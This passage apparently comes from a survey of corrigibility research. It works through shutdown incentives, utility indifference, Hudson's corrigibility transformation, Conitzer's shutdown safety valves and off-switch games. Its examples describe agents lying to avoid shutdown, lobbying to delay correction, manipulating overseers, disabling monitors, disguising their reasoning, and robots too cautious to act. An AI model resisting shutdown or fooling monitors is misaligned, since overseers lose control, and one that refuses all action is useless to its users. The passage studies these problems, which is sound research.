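To bring the two together, he borrows two conditions from shutdown instructability, a vigilant overseer and a harmless shutdown, which again guarantee an expected task utility of at least zero. The first example needs both, because shutdown is harmful there and a vigilant overseer alone would improve the result only to −1. But an assistant that gets nothing approved also meets the guarantee if shutdown is worth zero.

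### Why the guarantee weakens over many rounds

Nayebi's model of longer games lets the assistant create sub-agents, which inherit its five utilities. This avoids the successor problem as long as nobody alters those utilities. He proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

A longer game can also give the assistant a reason to avoid shutdown. With the example weights, it earns 515 per round by waiting and telling the truth, and loses 404 by lying. If shutdown would end these earnings and the discount factor is 0.9, the later rounds are worth up to 4,635, so the assistant gains by telling a lie that prevents shutdown.

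Theorem 3 excludes such cases by requiring each safety margin to exceed anything that could be at stake later. Nayebi says suitable weights exist only if the discount rate γ is below 1/3 at best, and otherwise suggests limiting the rewards. In fact, γ must be below 1/9, because the low-impact margin is at most α<sub>4</sub> but has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes all four safety weights and is therefore more than 4α<sub>4</sub>. With γ this low, the agent discounts even the next step so heavily that it hardly plans at all.

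The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is even weaker. Nayebi's bound is informative only if the assistant's expected task utility, in its worst round without a safety failure, is at least B. Since no round can be worth more than B, every round would have to be perfect, and even then the bound would allow no error. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee any benefit from a realistic assistant.

### When any risk outweighs any gain

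The robot that asks to do nothing illustrates a general problem with strict rankings. These rankings are called *lexicographic* because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. If safety comes first, the task affects the choice only between options that are exactly equally safe, and moving a vase is almost never exactly as safe as leaving it alone.

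*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised this problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In its example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, how sure must we be that he isn't innocent before we shoot? *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) discusses the same example.

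Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers to how much risk a ban should cover. If the ban covers any risk of a violation, it forbids almost everything. Courts could never punish anyone, and every action might break some forgotten promise. If it covers only violations that are certain to happen, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The third answer is to forbid only risks above some threshold.

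### Obedience as a tie

Strict priority works better for a requirement that many options satisfy equally well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies it to shutdown instructions. Values are *Archimedean* if enough of a lesser good can always outweigh a greater one. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 15 for obeying an instruction to shut down, and each task is worth up to 10. The bonus outweighs any one task but not two worth 10 each, and enough tasks would outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus would always outweigh the tasks, but then every outcome in which the robot obeyed would score infinity, so the robot couldn't tell a good job from a bad one.

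Benavoli and colleagues give each option two scores, one for obedience and one for the task, and obedience takes priority. If the instruction is to keep working, a good job might score (1, 10) and a bad job (1, 2). Disobeying might score (0, 1,000) and would still rank below both. The two jobs tie on obedience, so the task score decides between them.

They acknowledge that a rule such as "do not kill" is harder to rank strictly above the task, because a robot might refuse to drive out for a coffee in case it killed someone. They argue that a shutdown instruction is clearer and its consequences are easier to prepare for, as when a pilot can take over from an autopilot.

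But even these ties disappear if obedience is uncertain. If a moving robot has a one-in-a-million chance of not responding to an instruction to stop, its expected obedience is 0.999999, while a motionless robot's is 1. A robot that ranks expected obedience strictly above the task will therefore never move. The model also takes the human's instruction as given, so it doesn't cover an agent that talks people out of giving one.

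### How thresholds go wrong

With a threshold, the robot can ignore a one-in-a-million risk. Smith and Jackson object that two acts can each fall below the threshold while the pair exceeds it. If the limit is 1%, two trips that each have a 0.9% chance of injuring someone are each allowed, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8%.

The designer could apply the limit to the robot's whole working life. If each trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone, the robot can make 1,005 trips and must then stand still forever. Huemer makes the same point about courts, which would eventually have to stop convicting people no matter how careful they were.

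He also considers a separate limit for each person, which he finds can favour the worse option. With a limit of 10%, a soldier couldn't shoot one man who had a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but could launch a missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, because each inhabitant would face only a 10% risk.

Thresholds can also seem arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold for a person who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a game. Suppose keeping a promise is better than any ordinary good and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. Painting is then the better choice once the probability that the person promised reaches 50%, because for any level of value, painting is at least as likely as watching the game to have an outcome at least that good. This justifies the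 threshold, but a designer would be unlikely to want a robot to accept a 49% chance of breaking a safety rule.

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, offers a version that is also sensitive to how serious a violation is. The agent multiplies the seriousness of a violation by its probability, rounds the result, and uses the task to choose between options that tie after rounding. Suppose each death counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 1% risk of killing one person then rounds to zero, but a 1% risk of killing a thousand people counts as −10. A threshold on probability alone would treat the two risks the same.

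Barrington's agent can prefer to stay on and still have a duty not to interfere with its off button, so its designer doesn't have to balance two payoffs. But the agent has a reason to look for loopholes in its duties. It could also divide one certain killing into many small risks, each of which rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent takes more risks, but if the rounding keeps getting finer, the robot eventually runs out of permitted trips again.

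### Finite weights and a limit on the task

Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight and multiply that weight by the reason's probability. The table applies this method to a robot that gives an injury a weight of −100,000. A mistake in the robot's reward function gives the reckless trip its high value.

| Option | Chance of injury | Task value | Value minus risk | With task value capped at 20 |
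|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful trip | 1 in a million | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Fast trip | 1 in 1,000 | 12 | −88 | −88 |
| Reckless trip | 1 in 20 | 100,000 | 95,000 | −4,980 |

A robot that ranks safety strictly first stands still. One with a 1% risk threshold makes the fast trip, because it ignores differences between permitted risks. A robot that uses only finite weights makes the reckless trip. If the task's value is also capped, the robot makes the careful trip, and it would not leave a safe spot for any task if the risk of injury were above 1 in 5,000.

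Nayebi also uses finite weights and a bounded task, but he makes the weights so large that the smallest impact outweighs the greatest possible task gain. In the one-round game, a designer could relax this requirement for impact alone. If α<sub>4</sub> falls from 201 to 50, carrying the vase scores 520 and doing nothing still scores 505, so the same robot would ask to carry it. The proofs that the assistant waits and tells the truth don't use the third weight condition, so they still hold. The penalty for any impact above 0.4 would still exceed the greatest possible task gain.

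A cap on each trip's value isn't enough if one action can affect many trips. At up to 20 per trip, 10,000 future trips could be worth 200,000, so the robot might injure someone to avoid being switched off. The cap therefore has to cover all its future work. But 10,000 careful trips carry a total injury risk of about 1%, which is an expected penalty of 1,000. The cap must be above 1,000 for those trips to be worth making, and the robot would then also accept a single 1% risk of injuring someone if that achieved the maximum value at once.

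## Can the goal be rewritten so that shutdown costs the agent nothing?

Capping the task's value limits what an agent can gain by avoiding shutdown but doesn't eliminate that gain. Plain utility indifference is meant to reduce it to zero. It fails because the agent can gain by pressing its own shutdown button after bad news, and because the agent has no incentive to ensure that its successors can be stopped. Later proposals still have the agent maximise expected utility but change its utility function.

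### Setting the button from outside

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed *causal indifference*, in which the agent plans as if someone outside the world were going to set the button, whatever the agent does. As Carey and Everitt formalise it, the agent maximises

E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(no press)] + E[U<sub>S</sub> | do(press)].

The "do" matters because setting the button to unpressed, unlike learning that it is unpressed, gives no evidence about the coin. In the earlier example, a plainly indifferent agent builds an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. It values the arm at 10 because an unpressed button then implies heads. An agent that uses "do" still gives heads and tails equal probability, so it values the arm at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and has no reason to build it.

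Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to make its machinery stoppable. In the construction example, safe software lowers the project's value from 10 to 9.99 and leaves the shutdown score at 0, for a total of 9.99. With unsafe software, the project keeps its value of 10 but the shutdown score falls to −1,000, for a total of −990, so the agent writes the safe software.

This satisfies the fourth desideratum of Soares and colleagues, on sub-agents, by weakening the fifth, which asks the agent to maximise U<sub>N</sub> otherwise. The agent would give up almost 1,000 units of task value to make the machines stoppable, even if the real chance of someone pressing the button were one in a million. The designer can lower the weight on the shutdown term, but the agent will still ignore the real odds. Like Armstrong's indifferent agent, it would also make reckless bets, in this case that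 nobody will press the button.

### What the agent doesn't tell people

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can produce a shutdown-instructable agent if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough. The proof assumes that an obedient policy exists. It also assumes that the agent's best policies keep the human vigilant and make shutdown harmless, which is much of what a designer would want to prove.

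Nothing in the formula encourages the agent to keep people informed. The chatbot that tries to keep people talking gains nothing from having users who know when to ask it to stop, because in the first term nobody asks and in the second somebody always does. If flattery prolongs conversations and hides the harm they do, the chatbot will flatter its users.

The forum post *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* describes a more active kind of interference. When the agent imagines an unpressed button, it must consider cases where people want to stop it but the button won't go down, so they might use bombs instead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will want to stop the agent, and its task is worth 10 if it survives and 0 if they blow it up. The first term is then worth 5. If the agent can manipulate people into never using the bombs by giving up 1 unit of value,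 the term is worth 9.

Such an agent has a reason to influence the people who press the button, though not the button itself. Designers could tell people not to use bombs when the button fails, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic. The post attributes the problem to the agent's odd beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend, and leaves open whether any form of utility indifference avoids such beliefs.

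### A car factory that lobbies

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* returns to balancing the payoffs, and has the agent do the balancing. Its example of the problem is a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars at each step. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. People will press the button at the end of step 6, unless the agent builds one car fewer and uses the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

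Without lobbying, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for nineteen, which earns 310 before discounting. If each act of lobbying delays the button press by five steps, four acts postpone it past the end of the simulation, so the people never get to correct the agent. It then earns 492.

The agent stops lobbying if the reward for an electric car after the button press is raised to exactly 2. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. The designer has to find this value before the agent starts. If people chose it only when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby over that choice too. Holtman therefore follows Armstrong and programs the agent to calculate the balancing value itself at the moment of the press.

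Holtman uses this idea to build a safety layer that can go around any utility-maximising agent. He proves that the resulting agents meet all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues without weakening them, plus a sixth, but the proof covers only a large set of "non-hostile" universes. The agents also have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer, and researchers still don't know how to make an agent fail gracefully after such an attack.

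Formal properties like these may match what people mean by corrigibility only in some situations. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, but an agent that has to learn can make mistakes that weaken the layer. The design also deliberately treats every button press as a command, even one caused by a falling rock, because an accidental stop usually does less harm than failing to recognise a person's command in an emergency.

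Holtman recommends making the task's utility function as safe as possible in addition to using the layer, because people may not survive the discovery of a loophole. A later paper by Holtman describes an agent that provably meets all the desiderata but is still less corrigible than people would like. The desiderata can therefore be too weak even when a useful agent satisfies them.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

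Hudson's *corrigibility transformation*, presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026, covers any change to an agent's goal that people request through designated channels. Shutdown counts as one such update. The method changes the agent in three ways:

1. The agent can refuse any update at no cost, and decides whether to do so each time it acts.
2. For each action, it gets a reward equal to the total it would expect to earn under its original goal if it took that action and refused updates. It gets this reward whether or not it actually refuses.
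3. It gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

If Q(s, a, refuse) is the expected total for taking action a in state s and refusing updates, the new reward is

Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it doesn't.

Hudson's agent maximises only its next reward, so it has no reason to keep its goal for later. It can still carry out long projects because that reward is a forecast of everything that follows. The design therefore avoids the drawback of impatience in Thornley's Third Theorem.

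Hudson's gridworld, in which an agent can make a detour to a button that disables shutdown requests, shows what each change does. In the experiment, the tile on the direct route requests shutdown 90% of the time, and the target is worth 32, with a discount rate of 0.95 per step and a bonus of 8. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button makes it 14. If we treat each route as a single action, the values are:

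| Route | Updates | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct | accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Via the button | refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Via the button | accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

An agent with the original goal goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designer merely bans refusal, it takes the detour. Under the transformed goal, the detour only wastes time, because the forecast already assumes that the agent can refuse. The agent does best by going straight to the target and accepting any shutdown request. It gets its bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

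The agent has no reason to shut down after bad news either. The forecast for building the coin-operated arm assumes that the agent refuses the arm's request on tails, so the arm is worth 5, as in causal indifference. But Hudson's agent really can refuse, so its forecasts concern something that could happen, and it doesn't have to imagine a button that for no reason won't go down. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, an earlier forum post on the method, points out that forecasts based on surviving a nearly foolproof shutdown could depend on very strange possibilities, such as the agent living in a simulation.

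The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any change the action makes to the agent's beliefs or goal comes too late to raise that action's reward.

### How much performance survives?

Hudson proves that the transformed agent can collect as much reward under its original goal before the first update request as the original agent would. Assuming the goal survives every update, no other corrigible goal does better. The agent may even do better than one that couldn't refuse updates, because it puts no effort into preventing requests.

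The theorem requires that the original goal not value its own survival and that the same action have the same effects whatever the agent's goal is. The second condition could fail if people treat agents differently depending on their goals, but Hudson expects people to cooperate more with corrigible agents, so this failure would probably help. The forum post adds that the agent must choose actions by what they cause, not by what they are evidence for. Its author thinks training tends to produce such agents but knows of no robust way to ensure it.

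In practice, the agent has to learn what reward it would get by refusing updates, so it must sometimes actually refuse them. Hudson suggests that even when the agent chooses an action that accepts updates, it should accept them only some of the time, with a probability that changes during training. A reader of the forum post objected that an agent might need many steps in a setting where it can resist correction, which seems feasible only in a simulation. The author replied that developers could start with a model that already understands the world, and that the objection applies to training advanced AI in general.

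### Successors and spare parts

The basic transformation weakens the fourth desideratum. Hudson's agent forecasts a project's value as if shutdown will be refused, so it writes the unsafe software for the heavy machinery, as a plainly indifferent agent would.

Hudson extends the method by letting the agent refuse updates to its successors and sub-agents as well, and by penalising any action that creates an agent without the same corrigibility. The penalty exceeds the largest possible difference in value between actions, so the agent never chooses to create such an agent. The theorem again shows that performance doesn't suffer, but it compares the agent with one that already faces this penalty, so it leaves out the performance lost by making successors stoppable.

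The extension also needs a list of the actions that create uncorrigible agents. Hudson suggests that, in the short term, the list could cover training a neural network on an uncorrigible goal. That would miss ordinary control software for a crane. According to the forum post, "creating an agent" probably can't be defined completely, but teaching the category through training is more promising. The post also raises the possibility that this problem is part of the broader one of avoiding irreversible harm. People don't want a corrigible agent to start a nuclear war either, and a general method could cover both.

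The agent only partly meets the second desideratum. It won't give up anything to prevent a request, but Hudson notes that it has no reason to avoid preventing one when it loses nothing by doing so. Designers must therefore make sure that the agent always loses something by disrupting the update channels. Like Thornley's neutral agent, this one would take parts from the shutdown button if they helped with its task. Hudson accepts that an agent can block shutdown as a side effect like this, and suggests adding methods that make it act conservatively.

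### Tests of the transformation

Hudson tested the method on a gridworld with two kinds of shutdown tile, one of which was a designated channel. The agent was supposed to accept requests from the designated tile and disable the other. When the other tile was already disabled, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs, about as often as the designated tile requested it. No other kind of agent accepted in more than 10% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse shutdown pressed the button to disable the designated tile in 80% of runs. When neither tile was active, agents with the transformed goal always reached the target.

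Some of the rival agents may have needed more training. One group got a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown, four times the value of the target, yet accepted only 9% of the time. An agent that had fully learned this reward would have accepted whenever it could, and stepped back onto the tile if no request came. All the agents had also started by practising routes on which they refused requests.

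In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for every fruit it picked. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make it avoid unripe fruit. Ordinary agents rejected about 95% of the updates. Agents that couldn't reject them learned to leave supervised fruit alone, and picked 0.3 per run where fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. The transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of updates. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but where it was scarce, acceptance fell to 74%.

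Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat, and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it caught them.

| | Ordinary goal | Ordinary goal, monitor can be disabled | Transformed goal, monitor can be disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | – | 73.4% | 1.0% |
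| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal didn't stop the models from cheating, and wasn't meant to. An agent with a bad goal should keep pursuing it but let people stop the agent. However, the prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor". The fall from 73% to 1% therefore shows that the models followed an instruction, and is only weak evidence of what they would learn from the reward itself. Hudson expects training to make the behaviour more robust, but hasn't yet tested this on language models.

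### An agent that wants to be switched off

An agent that shuts down at once is one of the standard trivial agents. Another proposal starts with this agent but makes it work for its shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea from earlier work, especially by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, who discuss two ways to use an AI system's goal of being shut down. Designers can set up the system so that dangerous abilities would let the AI reach its off switch, or they can offer it access to the switch in exchange for completing tasks.

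In one version, the AI's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to do its task if it can't shut itself down. In the other, shutdown is its only goal, and people promise to switch it off if it does a reasonable job. In both versions, a weak AI does the task because it has no better option, while an AI that is much more capable than its makers expected switches itself off.

This drops the third desideratum, the ban on causing a press, and makes the fifth conditional on the agent failing to shut down. It also deliberately limits the agent's usefulness, since the agent is supposed to stop working once it becomes too capable.

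Conitzer places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, and the inner one is just weak enough that any worrying ability would give the AI a way out. For example, if people worry that the AI might gain unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox when the AI visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can make the inner sandbox open when the AI solves puzzles about what people think, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating someone.

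Ordinary tripwires are meant to detect dangerous thoughts or actions that an AI may try to hide, whereas this AI's goal is to set off the tripwire. The method also doesn't depend on people recognising that an AI is dangerous and switching it off while it is still making them money.

### Misbehaving in order to be stopped

A shutdown-seeking AI that can't reach its button has a reason to do harm so that people will press it. Soares and colleagues saw this danger in a high payoff for shutdown. The inner sandbox is meant to make reaching the button easier than doing any serious harm, but an AI too weak to escape can still cause trouble. A chatbot could insult its users until the operator switches it off. Switching it off rewards the insults, but if the operator keeps it running to avoid that, the off switch is no use against an agent that misbehaves.

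An AI that can reach the button may do damage while shutting itself down. Conitzer mentions an AI that turns itself off by blowing up the world, one that first builds other AIs to make sure it stays off, and one that delays while it changes the world to improve its chances. If the goal is only to press the button, the AI might find a way to press it without shutting down, then gather resources to press it again and again. If the goal is only to be off, any method of shutting down satisfies it. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down.

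Conitzer also considers an AI that helps similar AIs shut down, hoping they will do the same for it. It would do this only if it treated its own choice as evidence of what they would choose. Hudson's method also has to exclude this kind of reasoning.

The AI may also waste time looking for a way to get itself shut down. Conitzer thinks designers can arrange matters so that the AI soon does better by giving up and working. This is difficult if shutdown ranks strictly above the task, because even a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown would then outweigh a day's work. It is easier with finite weights. If shutdown is worth 1,000 and a day's work is worth 10, the AI should work, roughly speaking, whenever a day of trying has less than a 1% chance of success.

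### What would have to be true

Conitzer sets out assumptions under which the safety valve would work. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a lower set such that

- any AI with at least those abilities can escape the inner sandbox,
- developers test an AI between the two levels before they try anything stronger,
- that AI immediately escapes and presses the button, and
- developers then stop building stronger AIs.

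Nobody would then build an AI with the dangerous abilities, because an earlier one would have shut itself down and ended development. Conitzer calls the assumptions behind this argument strong and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. Designers have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and abilities must not jump suddenly from harmless to dangerous. The AI also has to pursue its stated goal, although training may have taught it something else, such as always finishing its assigned tasks.

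The last assumption is that developers won't keep restarting an AI that shuts itself down. They may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on. If they do this every time, while competing with others who do the same, the valve no longer protects anyone.

An AI might also escape only after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves. Going back to an older AI may not help if the escape relied on something new in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, because the older AI may be able to use it too.

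## Does uncertainty about human wishes make deference worthwhile?

The agents in the previous section know their goals. In another approach, designers tell the agent to do what people want but leave it unsure what that is. A person reaching for the off switch then gives the agent evidence that it is about to do something unwanted.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the general setting. A human and a robot receive the same reward, and both know how likely each possible reward function is, but only the human knows which one is correct. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither is rewarded directly for doing so.

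*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot only knows how likely each possible value of U is. The robot has the same three options as Nayebi's assistant. Acting without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch, is worth U, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for approval is worth U if the human lets it act and 0 if the human switches it off.

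A rational human lets the robot act if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever U turns out to be, so it is never worse on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −10. Acting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, and switching off is also worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the human blocks the action when it is harmful.

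The result holds only if the human's choice depends on U. If a random fault determined whether the robot could act, waiting would never be better than both alternatives.

### A confident robot and a fallible human

Now suppose that the robot gives the action a probability p of being worth +10, where p is at least 50%, and that the human makes the wrong choice with probability q. Waiting is worth 10(p − q) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot gains 10(1 − p − q) by waiting.

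| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Gain from waiting if the human never errs | Gain if the human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

In this example, the robot prefers to wait only if it is more likely to be wrong than the human. A small penalty for asking can also change its choice. With a penalty of 0.2, a robot that is 99% sure won't consult even a perfect human.

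Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. For example, they think a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This human lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, the human approves an action worth −1 about 45% of the time, and one worth −10 about 12% of the time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out when a robot defers to such a human. If its beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

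|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ = 10 and β = 5, the limit is 10, so the robot asks about an action it expects to be worth 8. If the robot learns enough to halve σ, the limit falls to 2.5 and the robot acts without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that robots that would each defer on their own may not defer as a group. If the value of two robots' joint action is the sum of the separate values, the robots defer together whenever each would defer alone, but this can fail when the values combine in other ways.

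### A robot that asks about everything

Designers could try to encourage deference by making the robot less certain about what people want, but a robot that knows almost nothing about this can't tell which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

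*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that repeatedly asks whether to shut off. It asks before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be practically useless.

If the robot takes the owner's time into account, it may instead never ask. Suppose it takes 1,000 small steps a day, each with a 99.9% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.1% chance of being worth −1. Asking about every step would gain 1 in total. If each answer takes owner time worth 0.01, answering them all takes time worth 10, so the robot doesn't ask. It will then make about one mistake a day that its owner had no chance to prevent.

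When a task repeats, a robot may also have a reason to disobey an order to shut off. In an example from Freedman and Gleave, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to find a better one. They fix this by letting the human answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot off. The robot can then infer from an order to shut off that it has nothing better to offer.

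People are also more likely to misjudge long plans, which gives the robot more reason to overrule them. Asking about one small step at a time reduces these mistakes but requires more questions. Freedman and Gleave point out that their disobedient robots usually pause or behave cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. They therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Gleave says he would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is unsure, provided it judges its own uncertainty well.

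### When the robot starts with the wrong beliefs

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey gives an example in which uncertainty about human wishes doesn't make a robot defer. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot think the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says.

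This leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the human's expected result by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so no instructions can make the expected result positive. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot always expects more from continuing than from stopping.

A switch that the robot is forced to obey does help. The human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot off if it takes the risky one. This strategy has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty robot will get around the switch if it can. Carey notes that a mistaken prior (the probabilities the robot starts with) could cause the same problem as the wrong sign.

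Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a trial period and check how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the model predicts them badly, the robot keeps obeying. Carey gives an example in which this check fails because the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order correctly, passes the check, and from then on always takes the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down again.

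Gleave replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that to his knowledge its inventors never claimed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. That is fair to the inventors, but people most need an off switch when they have made a mistake elsewhere in the system.

### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot may also run out of reasons to defer as it learns. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In its example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. The AI has a reason to ask about colours, but once it knows the answer, it has no reason to listen to people who don't want paperclips.

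As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that can't learn any more about its reward behaves as if it were certain of the average, so its uncertainty makes no difference to what it does. If it gives an action a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, it takes the action, because the average is 8.

A robot that expects to learn more later may also resist shutdown now. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, learn U with certainty some other way, and then decide whether to act. If U is equally likely to be +10 or −10 and the human errs 10% of the time, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 4, while disabling the switch has an expected value of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could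 create this incentive to resist shutdown.

Defenders reply that if the robot's prior includes people's true preferences, a robot that has learned them will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be bad for people. If it resists for any other reason, the problem is that its prior was wrong, not that it has finished learning. This reply largely turns the objection into Carey's. Gleave thinks a robot that has learned someone's preferences perfectly may be acceptable, but worries about one that is convinced its owner loves vanilla ice cream. If the owner asks for chocolate, the robot may conclude that the owner is reluctant to admit to such plain tastes.

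Rohin Shah responded that this risk can be reduced in standard ways, such as considering many models of what people want. This helps if at least one of the models is close enough to the truth. The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can write down a good enough prior. A robot with such a prior may do no harm when it stops deferring, but if nobody can write one, people still need an off switch that works when the prior is wrong.

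### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the original game knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the human and the AI each know different things. In one, an AI has code for deleting files and knows whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

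| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 should approve, because it is worth 2. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So even an AI that shares the human's goals and deals with a perfectly rational human can have a reason to bypass the off switch.

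Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if its information adds nothing to the human's, and never needs to defer if the human's information adds nothing to its own. It may seem to follow that telling the human more should lead to more deference, but a second example shows that this can be false. There are now three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| Value of running the code | Type A | Type B |
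|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best to wait for both types of code. The human then approves only when the version is 2.0, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the human sees the whole number, always waiting averages 7/6, but the AI does better by running type A without asking and waiting only for type B. The human then blocks only the combination worth −5, and the average rises to 8/6. The extra information makes the human better off and the AI less deferential.

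Letting the AI send messages can have the same effect. If it can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But when the number of possible messages is limited, adding one can change the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

A person may also not realise that the AI's decision to ask is informative. More information can then lead them to make a worse choice, so the AI could have a reason to keep them less informed.

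By definition, the best policies in these games give the human the highest expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this payoff may leave out part of what people want, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to increase that payoff could still do harm.

### Listening without obeying

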